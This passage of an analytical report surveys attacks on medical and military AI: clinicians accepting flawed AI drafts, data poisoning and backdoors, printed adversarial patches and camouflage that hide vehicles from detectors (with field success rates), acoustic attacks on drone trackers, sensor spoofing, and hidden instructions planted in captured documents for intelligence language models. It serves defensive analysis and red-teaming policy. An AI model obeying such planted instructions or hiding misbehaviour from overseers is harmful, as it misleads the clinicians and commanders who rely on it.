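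Routine work can weaken checking further. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary-care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some of which contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, the doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they missed two thirds of the errors on average. Doctors use AI because editing a draft that already reads well takes less effort than writing a reply, but that reduced effort also lets errors through.

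The strongest evidence that clinicians can catch a medical AI's errors comes from a randomised trial in cardiology. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists assessed complex cases with help from AMIE, a medical language model. They judged that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant false statements. The cardiologists usually identified these, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with AMIE's help. However, they described many of the false statements as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. AMIE would also correct itself when asked, whereas a model following hidden instructions might defend its answer.

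### Making the clinician a better check

Warning doctors about particular answers seems to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not.

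Of these experiments, this trial comes closest to testing the principle behind MEDLEY, that other models can show a person where to look. The result is encouraging but uncertain, as the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Because the errors were in the recommendations, the three rating models could check them against an accurate case description. If an attacker had falsified the patient's record, all three might have rated the false advice green.

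A hospital could also have clinicians record their own opinion before they see the AI's. That opinion would be independent of the model, though a falsified record or an edited scan could still mislead the clinician. However, diagnostic software seems to help most when its suggestions come early. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. Showing the AI's suggestions first may therefore be best for everyday accuracy but poor for security. Where a targeted error would do irreversible harm, some loss of everyday accuracy could be worth accepting.

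Forming an independent opinion also takes time, because a doctor has to read the original document to check an AI summary for omissions. Hospitals could ask doctors to do this for a random sample of summaries. This could reveal a model that regularly leaves out disease, though it would not protect every patient.

### Chatbots without a clinician

A patient who asks a chatbot for advice at home has no clinician checking the answer. Yang and colleagues point out that language models can write plausible justifications for wrong conclusions, which makes errors hard for non-experts to recognise. If trained physicians accept much of the bad advice they receive, patients are unlikely to catch more of it.

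Some protection remains outside the chatbot, because a patient who wants a prescription drug it recommends still needs a doctor to prescribe it and a pharmacist to dispense it. But patients need no one's approval to follow advice to buy a supplement, skip a vaccine or wait another week before seeing a doctor. Attackers might therefore do more harm with this modest advice than with a dramatic recommendation such as thalidomide. The company that runs the chatbot has to provide nearly all the layers of protection, including filters on answers and clear advice to seek care when symptoms are serious.

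### Do privacy laws get in the way?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that laws protecting patients also protect attackers. Their main example is the false-patient scenario, which only a comparison of many patients' records would reveal. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lets hospitals use records for operations or research, subject to conditions such as removing identifying details or obtaining ethical approval. Many hospitals avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection and restricts automated decisions that significantly affect a person. Abtahi and colleagues call this a paradox because a hospital may need evidence of an attack to justify the search that would find it.

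The same paper accepts that both laws allow processing for healthcare operations and legitimate security purposes, though a hospital would have to document its reasons, set up a formal monitoring procedure and avoid discriminating against particular groups.

Searching for suspicious notes before training a model is less intrusive than searching for suspicious patients and perhaps refusing to treat them, which would raise serious problems under privacy and discrimination law. Software could compare the wording of notes after removing names, and the hospital could leave doubtful ones out of the training data without changing anyone's care. This would be a reasonable place to start, though it might miss a scheme that only becomes visible when someone links visits to named people.

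The conflict between privacy and security is harder to avoid in federated learning. Hospitals choose it so that nobody else sees their records, and some systems also hide each hospital's contribution from the central server. If one hospital sends poisoned changes, the others may have no way to trace them, even if the law allows it. The European Health Data Space, which will link health data from 27 countries and about 450 million people, could face this problem at that scale. Abtahi and colleagues want its detailed rules, due by March 2027, to require robust aggregation, adversarial testing and security certification for vendors. They also think the Space's size could help, because differences between national health systems could expose a model that behaves strangely in one country.

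### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that companies sell as a medical device. According to Abtahi and colleagues, as of late 2025 the FDA's guidance called for manufacturers to manage a product's risks throughout its life, plan changes to the model in advance and monitor performance continuously. They found that the guidance mainly addressed drift and did not require tests of resistance to poisoning. The FDA had started to address attacks on AI more directly in draft guidance in January 2025. It named data poisoning, evasion and model theft as threats and recommended that manufacturers explain how their security testing covers the risks to the model.

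Monitoring for drift would probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. Planned changes add another risk because they let a manufacturer update a model within agreed limits without a new FDA review each time. If an update involves retraining on recent hospital data, poisoned records could corrupt a model that the agency has already cleared. Abtahi and colleagues recommend testing for poisoning before approval and again during use, which would address this if the tests could find a trigger that nobody knows about.

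Farhad Abtahi and colleagues say that neither the EU's AI Act nor its Medical Device Regulation specifically requires adversarial testing of medical AI. Abtahi was more positive about the AI Act in a 2026 interview with his university, Karolinska Institutet (*AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability*). He noted that high-risk systems must meet requirements for data governance, record-keeping, robustness and cybersecurity, and that providers must monitor them after release and report serious incidents. He expected these duties to make an attack easier to detect and handle, but thought prevention would remain difficult because poisoning can be so subtle.

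## How can an enemy deceive military AI?

An army has to assume that its enemy knows about its AI and is looking for ways to defeat it, whereas a hospital may use medical AI for years without anyone trying to deceive it. The enemy also controls much of the AI's input. For example, it can paint, cover or move its tanks to deceive software that searches for them in drone video. It may also capture a drone with a working copy of the model on board and test attacks on it in private. Unlike fraudsters, who need a trick that keeps working, an army might need to blind its enemy's detectors only once, on the night it advances.

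Armed forces already use AI for tasks where an enemy would benefit from deceiving it. The US Army has tested target-recognition software for drones with an operational unit, and trains it to find hidden and camouflaged targets, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) describes a US-led exercise in Morocco that used Project Maven, a system that sorts battlefield data and helps commanders choose targets. Staff made one decision in three minutes that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person still approved the target, but had less time to notice a deception.

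### From scene to action

Nathaniel Bastian, a US Army officer, manages research on attacks against military AI at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). In an interview with SIGNAL Media, *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he argues that attention has been "overly focused on the model", when an enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors and the links between them. The table, based on that interview and a diagram in Bastian's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), follows an uncrewed vehicle or aircraft from the scene it senses to the action it takes.

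| Step | What happens | What an enemy could manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Vehicles, people and terrain come into view | The appearance of objects, both in battle and while the other side collects training images |
| Sensors | Cameras and other instruments record the scene | The instrument itself, so that it records something false |
| Data links | Networks carry the recordings to the model or to storage | The data on the way, or the stored data used for training |
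| Model | Software identifies objects and maps the ground | The model's weights, or a stolen or captured copy that reveals its weaknesses |
| Decision | Software or a person chooses a route, a target or a plan | Usually nothing directly, because errors arrive from the earlier steps |

Two recent experiments attacked the early steps and measured how real drones behaved. *FlyTrap* (2025) used a patterned umbrella against three consumer drones that follow a person by camera. The tracking software locked on to a small part of the pattern and the drone flew too close, which could let someone catch it with a net. *Banshee* (2026) used sound to disturb the stabilised mount that holds a drone's camera, which made the tracker switch to the wrong target. The attack succeeded in at least 79% of physical trials on average and worked in flight on a commercial drone with closed software. Training the tracker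 to ignore printed patterns would not have stopped it, because the disturbance came from the camera mount.

False data can also affect equipment that the enemy never touches. In Bastian's diagrams of a ground vehicle, false sensor data directly distorts the vehicle's estimate of its position and its map of the terrain, and indirectly changes its route and speed. An enemy who made clear ground look impassable could therefore stop a supply vehicle without access to its controls.

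Later steps can also correct an error. A detector that misses a truck in one video frame may find it in the next, or an operator may see it on the screen. Testing a model alone can therefore underestimate the danger by leaving out other ways to attack the system, or overestimate it by counting mistakes that the rest of the system would have caught.

### Hiding a vehicle from a detector

Most of the published experiments on military-style deception are evasion attacks that try to hide a vehicle from a detector. Du, Chen and colleagues ran one of the first field tests from above in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021). They put a printed pattern on a car's roof, or laid three printed strips on the ground around it, and filmed from a building at 40 metres and a drone at 60 metres. They measured how much the patterns reduced the detector's confidence score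 for the car. Before printing the patterns, they had pasted them digitally into photographs, along with random patterns for comparison.

| Pattern and site | Random pattern, digital | Optimised pattern, digital | Optimised pattern, field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, street (40 m) | 29% | 71% | 66–80% |
| Roof, car park (60 m) | 51% | 88% | 25–79% |
| Strips around the car, street (40 m) | 22% | 81% | 25–57% |

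In field tests on the street, the roof pattern worked about as well as it had digitally, but in the car park its effect varied widely from car to car. The strips had beaten the roof pattern in the digital street images but did worse in the field. Woo and Lee (2026) suggest in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* that this is because a roof pattern moves with the car, while strips on the ground depend on exact placement and a steady viewpoint.

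In Woo and Lee's own digital tests, a random pattern on the roof lowered the detector's average precision nearly three quarters as much as the optimised pattern did. Average precision is a score that falls when the detector misses cars or raises false alarms. It was 56% on untouched images, 20% with the random pattern and 6% with the optimised one. Du and colleagues did not test random patterns in the field, so part of the reduction they measured there may have come from covering the roof at all, rather than from the pattern's design.

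In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) compared each optimised decal with an ordinary one of the same size. They simulated views from about 20 to 60 metres up, at angles of up to 70° from vertical. Against four detectors, the optimised decals raised the failure rate by at most 2.6 percentage points more than the ordinary decals did. Among models that label every pixel, the difference was about 60 points for one and less than 2 for another.

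Shrestha and colleagues printed decals and photographed them on die-cast model vehicles, and none of the attacks succeeded. The test was too small to prove that the attack fails once printed. They calculate that the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%, which is above the 12.1% rate in simulation. At the usual 95% confidence level, a bound of 13.3% corresponds to about 21 trials. A decal that worked 12.1% of the time would fail all 21 trials in about one in 15 such tests.

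Distance limits these attacks because the camera captures less detail. At the resolution Shrestha and colleagues designed for, a two-metre decal is about 36 pixels wide. From ten times as far away, the same camera would record it as fewer than four pixels wide, too few to show much of a pattern. A longer lens would restore the detail, so the limit depends on how many pixels the target covers rather than on distance alone.

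*Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the best field result among the recent tests. The researchers covered a full-size car in printed camouflage and recorded 150 samples from different distances and directions. They tested the camouflage against civilian driving models, which combine images from six cameras into a map of the surroundings. The model used to design the camouflage missed 50% of the cars it had detected in normal paint. Three models not used in the design missed between 42% and 64%.

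In the same test, an older camouflage designed to fool single-camera detectors made the models miss 29% to 43% of cars. The new design raised that share by 7 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. In simulation, the new camouflage had cut the first model's average precision from 0.62 to 0.19. Average precision is a different measure from the share of cars missed, so the two figures do not show exactly how much less effective the attack was in the field.

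Lyu and colleagues also simulated the effect of distance and direction. Average precision was 0.16 at 10 metres, 0.33 at 25 metres and 0.21 at 40 metres, where the detector was already weaker. Precision varied more in one direction, where it was 0.12 at 10 metres, 0.64 at 15 metres (as good as the overall figure for normal paint) and almost zero at 40 metres. An attacker who can't control the camera's position therefore can't rely on the camouflage.

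A single detection may be enough to reveal a camouflaged vehicle, so the camouflage has to work for as long as the vehicle is in view. If the detector had an independent 50% chance of missing the vehicle in each image, it would miss it in ten images in a row only about one time in a thousand. Real errors are not independent, because the same paint seen from a similar angle tends to cause the same mistake, but a moving camera still gives the detector new chances. The camouflage would be more useful against a weapon that has only a second or two to find its target.

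A second type of sensor makes the attacker's task harder, but *CDUPatch* (2025) and *MEC-Patch* (2026) each present a single patch designed to fool visible-light and infrared detectors together. *MEC-Patch* does this by combining materials that give off different amounts of heat. Physical tests in this field are often far from battlefield conditions. For example, *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale model cars.

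### Poisoned data and outside suppliers

An enemy may be able to poison military training data without breaking into a computer, because armies train their detectors on pictures of enemy equipment. Bastian's diagram includes changing the surroundings as a way to poison training data. Suppose the enemy put a conspicuous marking on all its missile launchers during peacetime exercises. A detector trained on photographs of those exercises might learn to look for the marking, and then miss the launchers in wartime after the enemy had painted over it. Training on varied images would make this trick less likely to work.

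Language models carry a different risk because they learn partly from the public internet. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports that the Pentagon offers staff commercial models through a platform called GenAI.mil. As a warning, the article cites a backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted using 250 documents, but soldiers would notice the gibberish it produced. Slightly biased intelligence summaries would be much harder to spot, though probably also harder to plant, as with subtle medical errors.

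The closest thing to a documented campaign is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov describes a study that concluded the network was trying to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda, and later research that found popular chatbots citing its websites. A chatbot can cite a site it has just found by searching, so these citations do not prove that the network changed any model's training. The chatbots were civilian, but an intelligence analyst who used one to summarise news could still receive the propaganda.

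Suppliers can reach parts of a system that an outside enemy cannot. A foreign company that provides a model, a labelled dataset or a drone's software could hide a backdoor in it, or a state could force the company to do so. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that, for an attacker who can get access, breaking into the computers around a model is often more practical than attacking the model mathematically.

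Armed forces can depend heavily on software that another organisation trains, as a public dispute in 2026 showed. During the dispute, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk. CBS News reports that the company had irritated officials by seeking limits on the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute concerned control over how the military used the model rather than sabotage. Maven was still using Claude as its interface in the Morocco exercise.

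### Hidden instructions in intelligence material

Intelligence staff have an unusual problem with prompt injection, because their job includes reading what the enemy has written. Captured files, intercepted messages and social media posts could all contain instructions meant for a language model. A model that followed them might leave a unit out of a summary, exaggerate a threat or, if it could use other tools, send information where it should not go. An enemy could do this without access to the military network if it made a good guess about which documents the other side would collect.

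The public demonstrations come from civilian products. ExecutiveGov mentions one experiment in which a malicious document made ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account, and another in which hidden instructions took over a smart-home system. Military versions may have stricter permissions, so these experiments do not show how often such attacks would succeed against them.

*Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts* describes a related danger: a jailbroken model could show users information above their security clearance. This could happen only if the model had access to that information. Maven's users can ask questions in plain English about what one officer in Morocco called "an ocean of data". Giving one system access to so much material makes this possible, but it also increases what a successful attack could expose or distort.

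A human approver may not catch a distorted summary. Doctors in the medical trials often accepted wrong advice. Commanders may behave differently, but they would still need to read the original reports to notice an omission, and three minutes would rarely be enough time to do that.

### What the war in Ukraine can show

There is evidence from the war in Ukraine that armed forces use AI in combat. Bastian's slides cite a *New York Times* report on drones that identify a target and then attack it autonomously, and on gun turrets that aim with the help of AI. An enemy could try to attack the models in these weapons, but the examples don't describe any such attack. According to the same slides, dated March 2025, more than three years after Russia's full-scale invasion, attacks on AI models had not been practically demonstrated in operational settings.

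Jamming and decoys are easy to mistake for attacks on AI. Jamming that cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot attacks communications, whether or not the drone carries an AI model. Such jamming can even encourage the use of AI, because a drone that navigates and finds targets by itself can continue without the link. Bastian's definition excludes ordinary jamming and hacking but includes electronic interference or hacking that makes the AI itself go wrong, for example by feeding it false sensor data.

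A dummy tank that fools a human observer is ordinary deception, even if it also fools a detector. It becomes an attack on the model when its makers exploit a weakness specific to how the model recognises tanks. Better training data might fix that weakness, but identifying a dummy that looks real to everyone requires other evidence, such as heat or movement.

To show that a drone in Ukraine missed because someone attacked its AI model, investigators would need the drone's recorded images and the model's output. They would also have to rule out jamming, bad weather and ordinary mistakes. An attack drone usually destroys much of that evidence when it hits something.

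### How serious is the danger?

DARPA has a programme to test military AI under realistic conditions, and the programme's page, *SABER*, describes the operational risks as "largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and can inspect the model. It adds that nobody has fully explored how an enemy might combine several methods of attack.

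Others infer a high risk from the laboratory results. *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts* cites a US Army Research Laboratory demonstration in which stickers on vehicles stopped AI from recognising them as military targets. It reasons that similar attacks could disrupt the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre, named the military among the five areas most immediately affected by attacks on AI. Kitware, which has a $4 million contract under DARPA's programme, writes that many AI-enabled platforms "remain vulnerable", though it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

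The main sceptical argument comes from the research organisation RAND. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues judged many attacks meant to hide objects "operationally infeasible", because they require too much knowledge of the target system and impractical ways of reaching it. RAND argues that ordinary concealment is more practical and more effective. Hartnett also led *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), which tested printed patches. According to Shrestha and colleagues, it concluded that the real-world threat might be lower than earlier work had suggested. The two studies share researchers, so they are not fully independent.

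RAND's comparison with ordinary concealment is still convincing. If a random pattern on the roof accounts for most of the drop in a detector's performance, an army may do nearly as well with a tarpaulin, which also hides the vehicle from people. The argument that an enemy wouldn't know enough about the detector has become weaker since 2022. The camouflage by Lyu and colleagues worked on three models that weren't used to design it, although all the models process images in a similar way. An enemy could also get much of the missing knowledge from a captured drone.

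The RAND study also covers little about attacks with other aims. Poisoning and prompt injection don't depend on a printed pattern that has to work at a distance and in bad light. An attack that makes a detector report a target where there is none could cause a strike on civilians or friendly troops, but the field tests of vehicle patterns described above measured only whether detectors missed the vehicles. The evidence supports modest concern about hiding vehicles from detectors, but the danger from other attacks is much less certain.

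Secrecy prevents either side of the debate from settling how easily an enemy can deceive military AI. Outside researchers usually can't test the detectors that armies use, so they attack civilian models, which may be easier or harder to fool. An army has good reason to save a reliable attack for when it matters, and to withhold the details if it has been deceived itself. The absence of public cases is therefore weak evidence of safety, but claims of widespread vulnerability are equally hard to check because military defences are also secret.

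DARPA's public results may not resolve this, because the most informative findings, about which attacks work on systems in service, would also be the most useful to an enemy. DARPA (2025) expects that researchers can do a good amount of the work in unclassified settings between its exercises, but Bastian's slides mark part of the programme as classified.

### The military threat profile

The most capable attackers are states, which can pay for research, build copies of an opponent's equipment and wait years to use a weakness. Their aims include protecting their own forces, making the enemy waste weapons and making enemy commanders distrust their own AI. Armed groups with less money could use published methods or practise on the same commercial drones their opponent uses. Insiders and suppliers may act for a foreign state, for money or because of a grudge.

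An enemy can change how its own vehicles look, or plant a misleading document where the other side will collect it, without access to a computer. To disturb a sensor, it usually has to get within range. Poisoning stored data or altering a model requires an intrusion, an insider or a compromised supplier. Knowledge of the model can be harder to get than access, and an attacker who has never seen the model can't easily tell whether a pattern will fool it. Capturing a drone or buying a similar product helps the attacker find out.

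A wrong output can kill people within seconds if a weapon acts on it without human approval. Requiring approval delays the weapon's response, but only for as long as the procedure allows. A missed vehicle may allow a surprise attack, and a false target may cause the deaths of civilians or friendly troops. Poisoned intelligence distorts plans over days or weeks. One flaw in a widely used model could affect many units on the same day.

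How soon anyone would notice the deception depends on whether they have another view of the scene. A ground vehicle that stops for no apparent reason attracts attention quickly. If a drone's detector wrongly reports an empty road, its users see no sign of a problem and may learn the truth only when the hidden force attacks. Even then they may blame bad weather, jamming or an ordinary error, especially if the drone and its records are gone. The attacker can make discovery less likely by using the method rarely, because each use gives the other side a chance to record it and retrain the model.

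## What layers protect military AI, and who tests them?

An army can't stop its enemy from repainting tanks or planting false documents, so its defences have to catch deceptive inputs as well as keep intruders out of its computers. It must also expect the enemy to cut its data links and leave it little time to think. The table lists the main layers of defence and shows how these pressures weaken them.

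| Layer | What it could stop | Effect of time pressure or a cut data link |
|---|---|---|
| Control of data and suppliers | Poisoned data, backdoors, tampered parts | Urgent retraining leaves less time to check new images |
| Hardened models | Evasion attacks like those used in training | A drone out of contact can't receive an improved model |
| Several kinds of sensor | Tricks that fool only one kind | Readings from other vehicles don't arrive, and a fast weapon may get only one look |
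| Limits on autonomous action | Strikes outside a permitted area, period or type of target | An order to stop may not arrive |
| Human decision | Errors that a person can recognise | The person has no time to check, or no contact with the weapon |
| Operating without the AI | Failure of the whole mission when the AI fails | A pilot can't take over by radio |

### Suppliers, models and sensors

Armed forces can refuse to buy from suppliers they distrust. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the US defence authorisation law for fiscal 2026 bars the Department of Defense from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek or from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The law allows waivers for some research and security work. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write contracts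 that keep any company or adversary from disabling, degrading or materially changing the AI they rely on, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. Such a contract gives the government a claim against the supplier if the supplier breaches it, but it would not reveal a backdoor.

Records of where data came from also have a particular weakness in war, because they would show that a photograph of an enemy exercise was genuine even if the enemy had staged the scene to mislead a detector. The risk grows once fighting starts, because an army whose detector misses newly painted launchers will want to retrain it within days, using images from the front that the enemy helped to create.

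Adversarial training prepares a detector only for patterns like those its developers tried, and an enemy with a captured drone can search for others.

Comparing different kinds of sensor makes deception harder, because paint that confuses a camera doesn't normally change a vehicle's heat or its shape as measured by laser. How much this helps depends on how the system combines their readings. If an enemy has a 50% chance of fooling a camera and an independent 50% chance of fooling a thermal sensor, the attack has a 25% chance of success when it must fool both, but a 75% chance when fooling either is enough.

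| Rule | Chance of hiding a real vehicle | Chance of passing off a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Report a target if either sensor detects one | 25% | 75% |
| Report a target only if both detect one | 75% | 25% |

The better rule depends on the task. An army might choose the first when watching for a surprise attack and the second when deciding whether to fire.

An attacker will also try to make the sensors fail together, for example with the patches designed to work against both visible-light and infrared detectors. Small drones are more exposed to this than ground vehicles. Bastian lists optical, thermal, satellite-positioning, laser and radar sensors for the ground vehicle that DARPA planned to test, but only an optical camera and perhaps a thermal one for the drone, which are the two kinds of sensor the patches target. A second drone could supply a view from another angle, unless jamming stopped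 the two from communicating.

### Limits, people and fallbacks

NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits its members to being able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It also commits them to testing the security and robustness of AI for defined uses throughout its life, under NATO or national certification procedures. These principles don't specify how much resistance to attack is enough.

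A remote off switch fails if the communications link is lost, but a limit built into the weapon, such as a boundary or a time after which it must stop searching, still works. Such a limit is only as reliable as the measurements it uses. If an enemy falsifies a drone's position data, the drone could leave its permitted area while its software calculates that it is still inside.

US policy requires human judgement, but not a person's approval for every shot. Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's main policy on autonomous weapons, calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person might assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon, which could then operate autonomously. In that case, the person exercises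 judgement before launch, so this human layer can't catch a deception that begins afterwards.

Senior officials normally review an autonomous weapon twice, once before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for an urgent military need, which removes a check when time pressure is greatest, but the department must then notify Congress within 30 days. These rules may be changing. Trump's June memorandum ordered the department to update the directive that sets them within 90 days, and the House and Senate have drafted their own requirements.

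If an operator approves each strike, they might recognise a truck under a printed pattern, but would be no better than the AI at spotting a convincing dummy or a falsified map. If the link is cut, the operator may see nothing.

Many drones fall back on AI if jamming cuts the radio link. Bastian's slides show how an enemy might exploit this by cutting off the pilot and then feeding false sensor data to the AI that takes over. Jamming causes a common-cause failure in this case, because it removes human approval, remote shutdown and manual control at once. A drone that landed or flew home when jammed would be harder to misuse, but an enemy could defeat it with a jammer alone.

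Other military AI has better fallbacks. Analysts can go back to reading the original reports, and soldiers can drive a vehicle by hand if it has controls for a driver. Both are slower, and an enemy who knows when the AI will be unavailable can attack then.

### The Pentagon's "security wrapper"

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) is the US military's main guidance on protecting its AI from cyberattack. It divides an AI system into a model and an infrastructure layer, the computers and software that host the model. The infrastructure "acts like a security wrapper" around the model by monitoring for attacks and helping staff respond and recover.

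The infrastructure needs a formal authorisation before anyone may use it, but the model does not need its own. Staff assess the model separately and add the evidence to the infrastructure's file, including who supplied the model, how developers trained it and how it performed in security tests. Adding a model to an approved system typically requires no new authorisation unless the risk has changed.

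This arrangement suits attacks that arrive through a network. Access controls can keep an intruder away from training data, and an integrity check can reveal that someone has altered the model's file. An image of a camouflaged truck, however, reaches the model through the camera as ordinary data, and a scan for known software flaws will not detect it. The department states that trust in the supply chain can reduce most of the threats that arise when buying and designing AI, but it accepts that paperwork and scans are not enough and calls for tests in realistic, contested conditions.

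The department also warns that an enemy could target the monitoring itself. False inputs and hostile queries might make the system so demanding to monitor that the defence becomes a burden. This matters more at the front than in an office, because a small drone has little spare computing power and may have no link to the people who would investigate an alarm.

The guide collects best practices, and military organisations choose which of them to apply. It does not cover existing systems, although the department encourages organisations to use it when they upgrade them. An official may allow an AI system to run without monitoring if the reasons are on file. The department concedes that there is no single answer to how much evidence is sufficient.

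A September 2026 instruction gave part of the guide more force. It allows staff developing proprietary software to use only AI services built to the guide's security requirements, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. It also requires human approval for AI-written changes to functions that affect security or safety. These rules protect military software from bad code, but do not test whether a targeting model can resist deception. The surrounding procedures may also change, because two months after publishing the guide, the Department of War (2025), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, announced a new five-phase approach to cybersecurity risk.

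### DARPA's red team

Realistic tests need people who know how to attack AI in the field. In March 2025 Bastian reported that no Defense Department organisation had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams, and that the department had no testing ground where these teams could combine physical and digital attacks. DARPA's SABER programme is meant to fill these gaps by building a model red team, with tools and methods that other defence organisations can keep using and updating after the programme ends.

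An earlier DARPA programme, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), announced in 2019, worked mainly on defences. Its researchers released public tools for testing defences, along with APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. The patches tended to be unreliable when distance, angle and light varied, but some still produced the false detections their designers intended. The researchers could also often flag the patches as anomalies. These results gave some support to doubts about how reliably printed patches work and to the use of input checks, but GARD did not test complete weapons in the field.

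SABER runs in four stages over about two years, SIGNAL Media reports. It starts with four months of planning, followed by nine months of exercises on uncrewed ground vehicles and nine months on drones. In the last stage, staff write up their methods and lessons.

In the ground exercise, one team tries to drive an autonomous vehicle across difficult terrain as fast as possible, while the red team tries to slow it down by misleading its perception. The drone exercise measures how many reconnaissance and strike missions are completed or failed. Each exercise includes four experiments, at the end of the first, third, sixth and ninth months, so the red team can learn from each experiment before the next. This simulates an adaptive attacker better than a single test would.

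Bastian scores the red team with the formula

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T is the time needed to produce the attack and C is its cost, both on a common scale. The three weights θ add up to one. A lower P, T or C gives a higher score, and the goal for the fourth experiment is a score 40% above that of the first.

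Suppose the weights are equal, a vehicle slows from 20 to 12 kilometres an hour, and time and cost are both 0.6. P is also 0.6, so R is about 1.67. The red team could reach its 40% goal by slowing the vehicle to less than 2 kilometres an hour, or by cutting both time and cost by about 43% with the vehicle still moving at 12. In the second case, the score would rise because attacks had become cheaper and faster, which matters in war, but not because they did more damage. Anyone using the results to judge a vehicle would need the speed, time and cost measurements separately.

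The test conditions address several weaknesses of laboratory studies. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the organisers will vary how much the red team knows, from full access to the model to almost nothing. They will also experiment with how easily the defenders could notice an attack. The red team has to consider several sensors at once, and its effectiveness depends partly on whether it distorts a human supervisor's decisions.

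SABER excludes language models, so it won't test how an intelligence assistant handles hidden instructions. It also assesses weaknesses without developing defences. The red team will report its findings to the owners of the vehicles and drones, but someone else must fix the problems and pay for another test.

Kitware announced its two-year SABER contract in May 2026. The company is developing physical attacks and works with Scientific Systems Company, which specialises in autonomous systems. If the programme's schedule began with that contract, the ground exercise would end around June 2027 and the drone exercise around March 2028. DARPA must approve any publication of the results.

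### What Congress ordered

Two sections of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, deal directly with the security of military AI. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the secretary of defence 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to set a department-wide policy. The policy must cover threats such as model tampering, prompt injection, model theft and supply-chain attacks, and set standards for testing and monitoring. The list of threats isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't name evasion attacks or deceived sensors. Section 1512 also required a review of current practice, with a report to Congress by 31 August 2026.

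The other provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), concerns what the department buys. It requires a security framework covering insider threats, data poisoning, tampering and theft, with the strictest protection for the most capable AI. The department must then add the framework to its contractor rules. Congress set no deadline for either step, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* points out, and asked only for a progress update by 16 June.

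Public sources don't show whether the department delivered the policy, the report or the update. Neither section requires publication, so the lack of a public copy doesn't prove that the department missed the deadlines. But without one, suppliers and outside researchers can't assess the policy.

The contractor rules may take much longer. Congress wants the department to build them, as far as feasible, on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether defence contractors protect their information. CMMC took years to finalise after Congress called for it in the fiscal 2020 law. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended CMMC's second phase, which was due to start in November, and began a review to reduce the burden on companies, according to Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt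 Reveals Compliance Gaps* attributes the halt partly to companies' difficulty in meeting the existing standards. Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026) reported that officials were still working through contractors' comments in September.

The law also affects who does the testing. One section requires the secretary to certify the decision to Congress before abolishing certain red teams that support operational tests. Another creates a team to assess the AI models the department uses. That team must produce its method by June 2027 and assess all "major" systems, those with at least 500 users a year, by January 2028.

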